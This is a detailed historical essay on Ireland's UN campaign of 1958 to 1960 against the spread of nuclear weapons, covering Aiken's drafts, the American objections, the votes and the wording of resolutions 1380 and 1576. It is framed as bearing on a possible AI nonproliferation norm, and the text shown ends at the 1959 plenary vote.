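# Ireland's UN Resolutions of 1958–1961 and Whether Small States Could Start an AI Nonproliferation Norm

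## Why Ireland took up the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas disarmament means that states that already have them give them up. The main legal instrument of nonproliferation is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which lets five states hold nuclear weapons and requires all its other parties to do without them. Ireland, a country of fewer than three million people with no nuclear weapons or nuclear industry, played a large part in the treaty's origins. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, introduced a draft resolution at the UN General Assembly in 1958 that failed, but by 1961 he had won a unanimous call for a treaty of this kind. His campaign bears on whether states with little power can establish a norm, a shared expectation about what states should do, before the strongest powers accept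 it. People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence.

### The nuclear situation in 1957

Three states had nuclear weapons in 1957: the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union (1949) and Britain (1952). France was close, and tested its first in early 1960. Sweden had the potential to build a bomb and a lively domestic debate over whether to do so, as the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll recounts in his chapter of Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime* (2024). The Soviet Union signed an agreement in October 1957 to transfer nuclear technology to China, but broke off the agreement in June 1959, according to Hautecouverture's *Non prolifération et désarmement* (2007), a French research note on Irish diplomacy.

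Disarmament talks had produced almost nothing since they began in 1946. In June of that year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union, already working on its own bomb, rejected it. Verification remained an obstacle from then on, because American governments would not accept an obligation unless they could check that the other side was keeping it, and the Soviet Union resisted inspection on the scale they wanted. There was also a deeper disagreement about where to begin. George Kennan, a former American ambassador to Moscow, argued in BBC lectures in November 1957 that weapons resulted from political rivalry, which therefore had to be addressed first. Aiken agreed with him. General disarmament remained the official goal, and while it was out of reach nothing prevented a fourth or fifth state from acquiring nuclear weapons.

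### Nuclear sharing after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. NATO's European members relied for their defence on an American promise to use nuclear weapons on their behalf, which strategists call extended deterrence. The launch alarmed Western Europe because Soviet rockets would sooner or later put American cities at risk, and the allies began to doubt that a president would then keep the promise.

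NATO responded in December 1957 by deciding to store American nuclear weapons on the territory of its European members, an arrangement known as nuclear sharing. US law kept the warheads under American ownership and control, while the allies supplied the sites and trained their own forces to use the weapons in a war. According to O'Driscoll's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama, the United States spent 1958 and 1959 negotiating such agreements with West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Turkey, Canada and Greece.

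The United States thought nuclear sharing slowed the spread of the bomb, since an ally with American warheads on its soil had less reason to build its own. The Soviet Union saw sharing as a form of spread, and worried most that West German troops would become proficient with nuclear arms. This disagreement made a simple ban on handing over nuclear weapons awkward to draft. An American warhead might sit at a West German airfield under American guard while West German pilots practised delivering it. A drafter had to decide whether the United States had handed that warhead over, or find wording that avoided the question.

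### What the General Assembly could do

The Assembly had 82 members in 1957, each with one vote. Its resolutions on matters of this kind are non-binding recommendations, but they publicly record what governments are prepared to support. Binding decisions on peace and security are made by the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them, and the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely stalled the Council.

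To bring a matter before the General Assembly, a delegation asks for an item on the agenda and submits a draft resolution. Other states may sign on as sponsors, which shows before any vote how broad the support is. Drafts on disarmament and security go first to the First Committee, on which every member state sits. There, delegations debate the text, propose amendments and vote, and a sponsor can still revise or withdraw the draft. A delegation may also request a separate vote on a single paragraph. If the committee approves the draft, the Assembly then decides on it in plenary session.

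In a roll-call vote, each delegation answers by name with a yes, a no or an abstention, and the record shows how each one voted. Abstentions do not count as votes cast. Most resolutions need a simple majority, while "important questions" under Article 18 of the UN Charter need two thirds. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Representation in the United Nations* reprints the record of 11 November 1969, when the Assembly adopted an 18-sponsor resolution on who should represent China by 71 votes to 48, with 4 abstentions. If the resolution itself had needed two thirds of the 119 votes cast, it would have required 80 and failed.

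A great power can abstain to withhold support from a popular idea without opposing it in public. A small state can therefore win a vote by a wide margin and still lack the one government whose agreement it needs.

Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swede who served as UN secretary-general from 1953 to 1961, encouraged smaller members to use this machinery to bring constructive proposals. He also favoured what he called preventive diplomacy. Ambitious Irish diplomats took Sweden's independent line at the UN as their model. Aiken held a similar view of the institution. Speaking in the Irish parliament, he conceded most of the standard complaints about the UN, including propaganda speeches, bloc voting and the veto, but still defended membership: "Through it small nations, if they do their duty, can compel a hearing" (Oireachtas, 1957).

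### Ireland's position

Ireland applied to join the UN in August 1946, when Éamon de Valera was taoiseach (prime minister). The Soviet Union vetoed the application that month, citing Irish neutrality in the Second World War and the absence of diplomatic relations between the two countries. Canada later assembled a package of applicants from both sides of the Cold War, and the UN admitted Ireland and fifteen other states together on 14 December 1955 (Royal Irish Academy and National Archives of Ireland, *Ireland 60 Years at the United Nations*).

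Irish neutrality was less settled than it later appeared. De Valera declared it in 1939, and it kept the country out of the war. In 1949 Ireland turned down an invitation to join NATO because no Irish government would enter an alliance with Britain while Northern Ireland remained British. Ireland then explored a separate defence pact with the United States, and Aiken himself did so in 1952, but the United States declined because it worked through regional alliances. Ireland also exchanged intelligence with Britain's MI5 and, from 1954, with the CIA. Its army had at most 10,000 poorly equipped regulars, and its defence in practice depended on the goodwill of Britain and NATO.

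The country was also strongly Catholic and anti-communist. In 1956 Liam Cosgrave, Aiken's predecessor as minister for external affairs, set out three principles for policy at the UN: support for the Charter, independence from blocs, and support for the powers defending "the free world" against communism. The second and third were in tension, and Cosgrave tended to favour the third. Ireland condemned the Soviet invasion of Hungary and co-sponsored resolutions against it. But it could still break with Western governments over empire. It condemned Britain, France and Israel over Suez, and its ambassador told the French delegation that a people with Ireland's history had to sympathise with the Algerian demand for self-determination. Cosgrave's delegation nevertheless took a middle position on the terms of an Algerian settlement.

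In March 1957 de Valera's party, Fianna Fáil, returned to government and Aiken became minister for external affairs. He had fought in the struggle for independence and in the civil war that followed, and Doyle, in *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, describes him as a man who knew violence at first hand. During the Second World War he had coordinated defence and run a censorship so strict that the Irish press could not say which side's cause was just. He had also held to Irish neutrality despite American disapproval.

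Two officials mattered most to what followed. Conor Cruise O'Brien had headed the department's new political and UN section since 1956 and wanted Ireland to take an independent line like Sweden's. Frederick Boland, the permanent representative in New York, was an experienced negotiator who leaned towards the West. He had advised Cosgrave to keep out of the general disarmament debates because the issues were complex and the powers too divided. Aiken sided with O'Brien on policy but relied heavily on Boland's skill and contacts.

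### The proposals of 1957 and the reaction

At his first Assembly session, in September 1957, Aiken called for foreign troops to withdraw from central Europe in stages and by equal distances, but he made no proposal on the spread of nuclear weapons. Under his withdrawal plan, Soviet divisions would leave East Germany, Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and American divisions would pull back to France and Italy. In the Oireachtas debate he cited a *New York Times* calculation that American forces could still occupy fifteen sixteenths of France and nineteen twentieths of Italy, with their strategic bomber bases unaffected.

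He worried that there was too little warning time. Short- and medium-range missiles with atomic warheads were already in service, and with the two armies face to face, a commander who misread a message or believed a false alarm could start a general war within minutes. He thought moving the armies apart would reduce that risk, even before any agreement on the weapons themselves. NATO governments and West Germany disliked the plan, and its resemblance to the Rapacki Plan, a Polish scheme for the same region, made it less welcome.

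The second initiative concerned China. The government on Taiwan held China's seat, and every year the United States got the Assembly to decline to discuss whether Beijing should have it. Aiken voted to hold the discussion, though he knew the motion would lose. He did not propose giving Beijing the seat, and he condemned its record in his short speech on the question.

The US government was unhappy with both moves. On 2 October 1957 the American ambassador, Scott McLeod, called on de Valera and Aiken in Dublin. *Memorandum by Frank Aiken* (Aiken, 1957), written the same day, records the conversation. McLeod said that the United States had counted on Ireland, as an anti-communist country, to support it automatically and to discuss every agenda item in advance. He asked whether that understanding was now over. He also argued that American divisions in West Germany propped up the region's governments,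 which might see any withdrawal as the first step towards abandonment.

Aiken replied that he had considered telling Washington about the European plan but decided against it. He thought there was a small chance that Moscow wanted a face-saving way out of eastern Europe, and that it would listen only if nobody could suspect him of acting as an American "stooge". On China, he had given the American delegation two clear days' notice. He was angry that the Americans had responded by protesting through the Irish embassy in Washington and trying to use Cardinal Spellman, the archbishop of New York, to make Ireland change its vote. He told McLeod that this was no way to do business with an Irish representative.

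The memorandum is Aiken's own account and presents him favorably. McLeod's version might differ, and even by Aiken's account the meeting ended politely, with talk of a visit by the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. But the pressure was real, and it continued in Ireland, where the opposition moved a parliamentary motion of disapproval in November.

The Soviet bloc was friendlier. A confidential report from the Irish mission in Ottawa, dated 12 December 1957, recorded an encouraging Polish response, and the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* lists it among the key documents of the campaign. According to O'Driscoll's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama, Polish contacts in late 1957 called Ireland's "non-bloc policy" very welcome, and one diplomat envied Ireland's ability to take a straight line at the UN while Poland was under pressure from powerful neighbours. These remarks show that an anti-communist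 Catholic state could get a sympathetic hearing in Warsaw, but they prove little about Soviet policy, since they were informal and the Polish government had its own troop and weapons plan to promote.

### What was Irish and what was Aiken's

Any small neutral state in the UN had several of these advantages. Like Ireland, Austria and Finland each had one vote, could submit a draft resolution, had no alliance partner to consult, and had good reason to fear a nuclear war in Europe. Any of these states could also have had Hammarskjöld's encouragement.

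Ireland had a less common combination of credentials. Its past under British rule gave it standing with the Asian and African states then entering the Assembly, and its religion and politics made it hard for Washington to dismiss as a Soviet mouthpiece. It also knew Britain, Canada and Australia from its years in the Commonwealth. Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union, could hardly have pressed Moscow and Washington with equal freedom. Ireland was also less detached than its rhetoric suggested. Hautecouverture cites Christophe Gillissen's study of Irish voting from 1955, which found strong support for the Western group and described Ireland as "a small progressive Western state". This was an advantage for a campaign that would need NATO votes.

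The change of government in 1957 gives some indication of how much depended on Aiken. Ireland had the same neutrality, history and diplomats in 1956 as in 1957. Under Cosgrave it was a moderate Western voice with an independent streak, but within six months of taking office Aiken was putting forward plans for central Europe. The comparison is imperfect, because Suez and Hungary took up Cosgrave's only full session and O'Brien had already written some of that independent streak into Cosgrave's main speech. Still, Ireland's neutrality, history and diplomats did not produce a campaign by themselves. Aiken was willing to spend weeks of every session in New York, he had de Valera's confidence, and he preferred small steps to grand schemes of disarmament. He also had a precedent in de Valera, who had spoken in favour of Soviet admission to the League of Nations in 1934.

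Historians disagree about Aiken's motives. Hautecouverture reads the activism as a young UN member's way of building a reputation and supporting its independence. O'Driscoll grants that a high profile was a side benefit but rejects the stronger charge that Ireland was insincere and opportunistic. The events of 1957 support O'Driscoll's view. A minister who wanted only prestige had easier ways to get it than casting a losing vote on China, which brought him a rebuke from Washington and a campaign by the opposition at home.

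### The value of a promise that costs nothing

Critics in Dublin later objected that a country with no nuclear industry and no wish for a bomb had no business instructing countries that had them. Aiken's defenders could reply that Ireland was credible for the same reason.

The defenders were right about Ireland's motive. Ireland had no weapons programme to protect and no rival it wanted to hold down, and nobody could suspect it of writing a loophole for itself. In Sweden, the governing party's committee on atomic weapons kept the option of a bomb open by postponing a decision in November 1959, so a Swedish draft would have raised the question of whether Sweden meant to abide by it.

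In 1958, Aiken proposed that states with nuclear weapons promise not to hand them over, in exchange for a promise by states without them not to make or accept them. Ireland's own promise gave other states almost no reassurance, because nobody expected Ireland to build a bomb anyway. Ireland also enjoyed the informal protection of American and British forces without paying for it or hosting them, which made it easy to recommend restraint to countries that faced Soviet divisions across a border.

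The objection holds for Ireland's own promise but weakens the proposal much less. A state that drafts terms for others needs them to trust its motives, and it can have that trust without giving anything up. But Ireland could not start the exchange by its own example. That depended on states with a real option of building the bomb to give up, such as Sweden and West Germany, and on the governments that already had it.

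## The 1958 proposal and why it failed

Aiken first asked the General Assembly to limit the number of nuclear states during its opening debate on 19 September 1958. In *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly*, Aiken (1958) argued that complete nuclear disarmament was out of reach for years. Inspectors could not confirm that a state had destroyed all its weapons, and a few hidden ones could do enormous damage, so the largest powers would keep their arsenals. For the time being, he hoped for a stable stalemate in which each great power knew that starting a general war would mean its own destruction. He thought every additional nuclear power would make war harder to prevent.

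### The exchange of promises

The September speech set out three steps. The nuclear powers would first promise not to supply nuclear weapons to any other country. The Assembly would then call on all other states not to make or acquire them. Finally, those states would sign a convention renouncing the weapons and accepting UN supervision of their civilian nuclear programmes. Aiken counted four members of the "nuclear club", including France, which had not yet tested a bomb. He also wanted special arrangements for important states outside the UN. He named none, but communist China and West Germany fit his description.

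He admitted that the plan asked more of the larger non-nuclear states than of small ones. Under the plan, UN supervisors would check the states that gave up the option of a bomb, but nobody would check whether the nuclear powers were passing bombs on.

A warm reception encouraged Aiken to draft a formal text, according to O'Driscoll's essay for the Wilson Center. But most delegations that autumn were focused on nuclear tests and their effects on health. The United States and sixteen other countries had proposed a draft resolution urging the three powers that had tested weapons to agree on a suspension at talks due to open in Geneva on 31 October. When Aiken addressed the First Committee on 17 October, he offered an amendment that was much narrower than his September plan and attached the exchange of promises to this draft. The Irish government released the speech and the texts together in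 Aiken's *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958).

| | Speech of 19 September | Amendment of 17 October |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers covered | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France | The parties to the Geneva test talks: United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| Their promise | Not to supply nuclear weapons to any other country | Not to supply nuclear weapons to other states |
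| Promise of the other states | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Not to begin making them |
| Duration | Permanent | While the talks last, and during any test suspension that results |
| Monitoring | UN supervision of the non-nuclear states' civilian programmes | None |

Aiken said he had added the time limit to match the seventeen-power draft and attract more votes. He also openly described the temporary measure as a step towards a ban that would last until nuclear weapons were abolished, which gave any government that disliked a permanent ban a reason to resist the temporary one.

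The amendment's drafting left gaps. France was not a party to the Geneva talks, so the request to withhold weapons from other states did not apply to it. It was also unclear whether France, months from its first test, was already "producing" them. Aiken told the committee that under the amendment non-nuclear states would be asked not to manufacture or acquire the weapons, but the paragraph addressed to those states covers only manufacture.

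His second text, the 1958 draft, contained no promises, so any government could have voted for it without changing its defence policy. Its first paragraph restated the UN's goal of general disarmament. The second recognised a danger that more states would acquire nuclear weapons, which would aggravate international tension and make disarmament harder. The third would have set up a commission to study the problem and recommend measures to the Assembly's next session.

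### Why more nuclear states would be worse

Aiken told the committee that the danger would probably grow in "geometric progression" as the number of nuclear states rose. His argument was qualitative. He argued that the existing nuclear powers were rich, heavily urban countries with a great deal to lose, and their opponents could retaliate. Nuclear weapons would become simpler and cheaper, as other military inventions had, and would spread to states with less to lose. The first state in a region to get one would have a large but temporary advantage over its enemies, and would be tempted to exploit that advantage before it disappeared.

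Aiken expected nuclear weapons to reach revolutionary organisations eventually, because portable arms had always spread from great powers to smaller ones and then to insurgents. Local wars nearly always drew in the great powers as patrons, so a desperate small country that used one obsolete Hiroshima-type bomb in a local quarrel could set off a world war.

Counting pairs of possible enemies gives some support to the claim about growth. Three nuclear states form three pairs, four form six, and ten form forty-five, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states, though more slowly than a geometric progression. Aiken's claim that the stalemate would fail among small countries is weaker, because two small rivals might come to deter each other much as the large ones did. His argument is strongest for the period when only one rival has the bomb.

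He relied on that period when he spoke again on 31 October. Some delegations had complained that his plan was undemocratic. According to the official record, the United Nations' *First Committee 970th Meeting* (1958), he asked whether they wanted an "atomic democracy" in which every state was armed. He said many people thought the world would never get that far, because the stage at which many states had the bomb would be even more dangerous than the present. States, and even factions within states, would have a decisive temporary advantage and might not show the restraint the United States had shown after 1945.

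### Four objections and Aiken's replies

In the October speech Aiken raised four objections to his own plan and answered them. The first was that it divided the world into nuclear "haves" and "have nots", which conflicted with the equality of sovereign states. He replied that a state keeps a right it chooses not to exercise, just as states limit their own freedom in any treaty. He added that a country able to build the bomb would gain more respect by refusing to. His legal argument is sound. But a month earlier he had told the Assembly that it would be recognising the "privileged status" of certain powers as the only ones entitled to nuclear weapons, and in October he denied wanting to establish any such principle. The inequality was real, and he made a better defence on 31 October when he argued that the alternative was more dangerous.

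Aiken called the objection about harm to alliances hypothetical because no nuclear power had yet found it necessary to put its weapons under the control of a non-nuclear ally. He added that alliances change, and a government that hands over a weapon cannot be sure who its friends will be later. He was right about control, but nuclear sharing was already under way, so NATO's members had a concrete plan to protect. Aiken objected only to giving weapons to allied forces outright, not to storing them under the nuclear power's own units, but the amendment used the word "supply" without making that distinction.

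Aiken's answer on testing holds up best. Some delegations thought that ending nuclear tests would also stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Aiken pointed out that a technically capable state could stockpile bombs without testing them and be practically certain that they would work. The United States had used the Hiroshima design in war without a prior test explosion. A state could also receive finished weapons from a nuclear power, which a test ban would not prevent.

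He conceded that the fourth objection, the lack of monitoring, had more substance than the others, because there was probably no sure way to detect a secret delivery of weapons between states. But he argued that a nuclear power would have little reason to cheat. The world would learn who had supplied the weapon if the ally ever used it, and the supplier would also have given away part of its own power and influence.

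This gives the nuclear powers a motive for keeping their promise, but it does not establish that they would, and exposure after a bomb has gone off comes too late for the victim. The Soviet Union was still bound by its 1957 agreement to pass nuclear technology to China, so at least one nuclear power had seen some advantage in sharing. American officials doubted that embarrassment would restrain Moscow. When Irish diplomats repeated the argument before the 1959 session, the Americans answered that the Soviet Union had a long record of defying Assembly resolutions, according to a telegram signed by Dillon, a senior State Department official. Aiken's reply also covers only the transfer of weapons, not a state secretly building its own, a problem that UN supervision in the September plan would have addressed.

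### Two rivals and a joint promise

On 31 October, Aiken explained why the nuclear powers had to promise first not to transfer weapons. As long as they were free to transfer them, a non-nuclear state might fear that its enemy would receive one, and it would then try to build its own instead of agreeing not to.

In a hypothetical example, two rivals each rate the outcome 4 if neither has the bomb, 3 if only they have it, 2 if both do, and 1 if only the other does. Each would rather that neither armed, but if one expects the other to arm, it does better by arming too. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

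Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B staying without a bomb. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is above one half.

Now suppose that A sees a 20 per cent chance that B will build a bomb and a separate 60 per cent chance that a patron will give B one. Then *p* is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and A arms although it would prefer that neither did. A promise from B alone is not enough, because even if A believes it completely and puts the first risk at zero, *p* rises only to 0.4. If the patrons promise as well, and A then puts each risk at 10 per cent, *p* becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and A holds back. B can reason the same way about A, so in this example the joint promise keeps both unarmed by changing what each expects of the other.

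The promise cannot reduce the harm to a country that holds back while others arm. Suppose A could not survive being the only unarmed country and rates that outcome at −5 instead of 1. Restraint is then worth 9*p* − 5, and A will hold back only if *p* is above 0.875. The joint promise gives a *p* of 0.81, which is no longer enough. If inspection cut each risk to 5 per cent, *p* would be about 0.90 and A would hold back again.

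A also cannot tell from a promise which kind of rival it is facing. If B secretly wants to be the only one with a bomb, it has every reason to sign and then build, and its signature looks the same as an honest one. So Aiken was right that an exchange of unverified promises could prevent some arms races between states that did not want the bomb for its own sake and were driven by mutual fear. But a state that faced a ruthless or secretive rival could reasonably demand verification.

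### The American objections

The United States had decided against the idea before Aiken's October speech. On 6 October the State Department told its UN delegation that an Irish resolution on these lines was "potentially dangerous". The delegation was to try to talk the Irish out of introducing it, and to urge the British and French to do the same. The telegram, since declassified, listed six points to make:

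1. The United States could not accept a call on nuclear powers to withhold weapons from other countries, because without a comprehensive disarmament agreement it had to reserve the right to supply them for its defence arrangements. The Soviet Union could easily evade such a rule, while the West would have to obey it.
2. While nothing limited the Soviet bloc's conventional forces, the West should not accept limits on its freedom to deploy a strong nuclear defence.
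3. The United States sympathised with the aim, and its law already forbade transferring custody of its weapons to allies. But it thought that only a disarmament agreement with thorough inspection, covering other forces too, could realistically control the spread.
4. Treating nuclear weapons separately would strengthen the Soviet campaign to prohibit their use, inhibit the West's reliance on them for deterrence, and draw attention away from conventional forces.
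5. Nobody could enforce a limit on who possessed nuclear weapons, because nobody could detect existing stockpiles.
6. A substantive disarmament resolution might poison the atmosphere for the Geneva talks, so the Assembly should keep its treatment of the subject uncontroversial.

The points about inspection and Soviet evasion were serious, and Aiken admitted that the one about inspection was. The first and third points are in tension, since the department cited a law against giving allies custody of the weapons while insisting on a right to supply them. The law could change, and the department wanted to keep that possibility open. All six points applied much more strongly to the amendment than to the 1958 draft, which only proposed a study.

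Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, reported on 23 October that the Irish proposals had little positive support and that the votes of NATO members and other allies could apparently defeat both. But he expected many African, Asian and Latin American delegations, and some allies, to abstain because they agreed with the principle. He had also found no argument against the proposals, especially the study, that he could use in public without appearing to favour the spread of nuclear weapons. He suggested adding some acceptable language on the subject to the seventeen-power draft, since delegations find it easier to vote down an embarrassing text when they have something else to support.

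Dulles sent new arguments the next day. In this second telegram, the State Department (1958) objected mainly that the United States could not accept any obligation whose observance nobody could check. It proposed instead a worldwide halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, which it thought inspectors could fully control. It also predicted that states would ignore an isolated ban on transfers when their survival was at stake. It objected to the study because a new committee would end up examining the whole disarmament problem, and the UN already had a Disarmament Commission for that.

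The telegram also contained a reason that Lodge could not use publicly. Critics would say that nuclear sharing spread nuclear weapons, even though the United States kept custody of the warheads, and they could quote a resolution against dissemination to support their case. This helps to explain why the United States resisted even a commission of inquiry, to which the argument about verification hardly applied.

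Its allies had no better public case. David Ormsby-Gore, a British minister, told the House of Commons in May 1959 that his government sympathised with the Irish wish to help but did not think the proposal "would achieve the desired result". When a Labour member asked him exactly why Britain had abstained, he repeated this almost word for word (Hansard, 1959). American diplomats who lobbied Aiken in private reported that their arguments had not impressed him and judged further attempts "futile", according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*.

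### The vote of 31 October

The First Committee voted on the evening of Friday 31 October, the day the Geneva talks opened. It had nine draft resolutions to consider and did not finish until after one in the morning. Aiken moved to adjourn so that delegations could study his draft in detail, and lost by 36 votes to 26, with 16 abstentions. The committee then adopted the seventeen-power draft without the Irish amendment, though Ireland still voted for it.

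When his own draft came up, Aiken asked for a roll-call vote on only the second paragraph, which recognised the danger of more nuclear states. The committee approved it by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. He then withdrew the whole draft, saying that he did not wish to insist on any particular method of study and hoped the Disarmament Commission would give the matter priority.

The whole Soviet bloc voted for the paragraph, along with Sweden, Finland, India, Indonesia, Ghana, Pakistan, Mexico and others. Every NATO member in the UN except Iceland abstained, including the United States, Britain and France. Iceland's delegate later called the paragraph "a timely warning" in the United Nations' *779th Plenary Meeting* (1958). Some states that were not Western allies also abstained, including Yugoslavia, Austria, Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia.

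The following May, Aiken gave the Irish parliament four reasons for the withdrawal, recorded in the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959). He said that the vote had achieved his main purpose, that forcing a division over machinery would have been wrong, and that a new Disarmament Commission could take up the proposals. He also said that many governments had not had time to study the full text and might have voted against it, which would have damaged the chances of a later agreement.

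Aiken's own ambassador, Boland, was blunter. In *Letter from Frederick H. Boland to Con Cremin*, he told the head of the department in Dublin that Aiken had been determined to force a vote and changed his mind only at the last minute. Had he not, Boland expected "a very heavy adverse vote", probably including every member of the Western camp. Lodge's count a week earlier had also suggested that the vote would go against Aiken. The two Irish accounts are compatible, but Boland's makes it clear that Aiken withdrew to avoid defeat.

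Aiken was left with a modest result. The paragraph asked nobody to do anything, fewer than half of the 81 members had voted for it, and the governments whose consent mattered most to NATO had withheld theirs. But no government had voted against it, so none would have to reverse a recorded position to support a stronger text later. Some of the governments that abstained were also not firmly opposed. Australia's delegate explained that he had abstained only to avoid endorsing the proposed commission, and that his government considered the problem very important. Aiken could return in 1959 and ask governments what they meant to do about a danger that none of them had denied. Boland did this in the memorandum supporting Ireland's new agenda item that year, opening it with the 1958 initiative.

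The withdrawal also won some goodwill. Boland reported that delegations appreciated being spared the embarrassment of voting against the draft. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, told Aiken that he was glad too, because a vote would have pushed governments into declaring against the principle. Aiken passed this on to Lodge soon afterwards, according to a telegram from the US Mission to the United Nations. Aiken argued that Moscow would keep a promise not to transfer nuclear weapons because it wanted to retain control over China and was "terrified" of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He said that enforcement was desirable but not essential.

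Lodge did not endorse the argument, but he told Washington that Aiken's views were hard to oppose effectively in public and that Aiken had got hold of a "real bell ringer in international politics". He recommended that officials there receive Aiken and try to influence him in America's favour.

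## The 1959 and 1960 resolutions

By the summer of 1959 Ireland was looking for a text that the United States could vote for. Boland reported to Dublin on 26 June that he had sounded out the UN Secretariat, where an official named Protitch thought the proposal helpful, and that signals from the Eastern bloc were encouraging. According to O'Driscoll's notes for the Wilson Center, he had also strengthened his links with James W. Barco, second-in-command of the American mission, hoping to work out a resolution that Washington could tolerate.

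Aiken nearly complicated this work with a protest. The United States was signing agreements to give some NATO allies information about nuclear weapons, and he feared that this would make their spread harder to stop. Eoin MacWhite, a first secretary in his department, concluded that the agreements covered only what allied troops needed to know to train with American weapons stationed in their countries, and advised him that a strong denunciation would be counterproductive. Aiken let the matter drop, and on 14 July MacWhite sent a notice about Aiken's concerns to every Irish mission except the one in Washington. This protected the talks with the Americans, but Ireland was now tolerating the training of West German troops with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union particularly disliked.

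The United States still objected to the Irish proposal. In a telegram to its Dublin embassy before the 1959 session, the State Department called the lack of verification perhaps the most important reason for rejecting it. The department also complained that the proposal treated the two superpowers alike, although only the American government faced public pressure to obey Assembly resolutions. It expected Moscow to use the debate to attack the deployment of American weapons abroad.

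Ireland responded to these objections by asking for less. After three revisions, the final draft left the exchange of promises for study by a new disarmament committee of ten nations, five from each side of the Cold War. In October 1959 the State Department wanted the Irish to understand that American support depended on the wording at that time. It added that accepting this wording might prevent further attempts at compromise from producing something more objectionable.

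### The two texts

The Assembly adopted resolution 1380 on 20 November 1959 and resolution 1576 on 20 December 1960. Their operative paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's recommendations, differ a good deal.

| Paragraph | Resolution 1380 (1959) | Resolution 1576 (1960) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests that the ten-nation committee consider how to avert the danger of more nuclear states. This includes the feasibility of an agreement, subject to inspection and control, under which nuclear powers would not hand over control of the weapons to any nation without them, and other powers would not manufacture them | Calls on all governments to make every effort to reach a permanent agreement against wider dissemination |
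| 2 | Invites the committee to include its results in its report to the Disarmament Commission | Calls on nuclear powers, as a temporary and voluntary measure until then, not to relinquish control of the weapons to any nation without them, and not to pass on the information needed to manufacture them |
| 3 | None | Calls on other powers, on the same temporary and voluntary basis, not to manufacture the weapons or otherwise try to acquire them |

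Governments that voted for the 1959 resolution agreed only that a committee should study an idea. The 1960 resolution called for immediate restraint. It also dropped inspection from the immediate measures and kept it only in the preamble, as a feature of the permanent agreement.

The new clause on information covered only what a country would need to manufacture a bomb, so the American training agreements that had worried Aiken in 1959 could continue.

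### Control and possession

Both texts concerned handing over "control" of nuclear weapons, but neither defined the word. On an ordinary reading, control means deciding whether a weapon may be used, and possession means physically holding it. The same state usually does both, but under nuclear sharing one state could hold a weapon while another decided whether it may be used.

Suppose an American bomb is in a locked store at a West German airfield, under American guard. The United States has both possession and control. If ground crew then load the bomb onto a West German aircraft on alert, but American officers must release it before it can be used, the United States still has control. It is much less clear who has possession, since the bomb is now attached to a West German aircraft with a West German pilot. If the American president releases the bomb in a war, West Germany has both.

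A ban on transferring control therefore permits the locked store and the alert aircraft, and forbids only the release. A ban on transferring possession might also forbid the alert aircraft. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on stationing nuclear weapons abroad, which would have ruled out even the locked store.

The Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews that the allies were starting to discuss, would have been harder to classify. The United States might have kept a veto over firing and argued that it had therefore kept control. It was also unclear whether "any nation" covered an alliance. The wording did leave the United States free to supply Britain, which already had its own nuclear weapons.

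Aiken described his 1960 draft more strictly than it was written. He told the First Committee on 1 December that the nuclear powers could keep their weapons provided they stayed "in the possession and under the control of their own forces", as the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1120th Meeting* (1960) records. The operative paragraphs included only the condition about control. A NATO government with American bombs on its aircraft had reason to wonder which standard it would later have to meet.

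### The vote of 1959

The First Committee debated the draft on 16 November 1959 and approved it by 66 votes to none, with 13 abstentions. The United States voted in favor. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959), Lodge explained that sending the question to the ten-nation committee did not imply that it could be settled separately from the rest of disarmament. The United States had made keeping the two together a condition since 1958, and the new text met it.

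Britain also voted yes. Six months earlier Ormsby-Gore had told the House of Commons that the Irish idea would not achieve its purpose, but a study did not commit his government to anything, and Britain had a seat on the committee that would conduct it. Turkey, which was negotiating to host American weapons, said openly that it could support the draft because it was purely procedural.

The Soviet bloc, which had voted for Aiken's paragraph in 1958, now abstained. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, objected that the draft did nothing about nuclear weapons outside their owners' territory and so gave "tacit approval" to what NATO was doing. Bulgaria's delegate, Tarabanov, identified the gap in the wording most precisely, saying that as long as the producing country kept control, it could go on moving weapons to its allies and even set up new nuclear bases. He also thought it strange that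 inspectors would check the countries without nuclear weapons when no disarmament agreement bound the others.

Tarabanov had read the text correctly. Aiken replied that Poland's 1957 proposal for a nuclear-free zone in central Europe had also left out foreign bases, and that the ten-nation committee could consider more than the Irish suggestion. This answered the charge that a limited proposal was improper, but the gap remained, and Aiken could not have closed it without losing the NATO votes he had just gained.

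France, three months from its first nuclear test, abstained. Its delegate, Jules Moch, said that France did not want a monopoly to form while its holders remained free to continue the arms race. He also argued that nobody could reliably control transfers of weapons, and that real disarmament had to come first, beginning with a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons. He would not vote against the draft, however, because he thought such measures could follow later.

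Spain's delegate, whose country had no nuclear weapons, made a harsher criticism. He saw little value in renunciation "by those who had nothing to renounce", which he called a superfluous tribute to those who had everything. Spain abstained in the committee but supported the draft in plenary session four days later, when the Assembly adopted it by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions.

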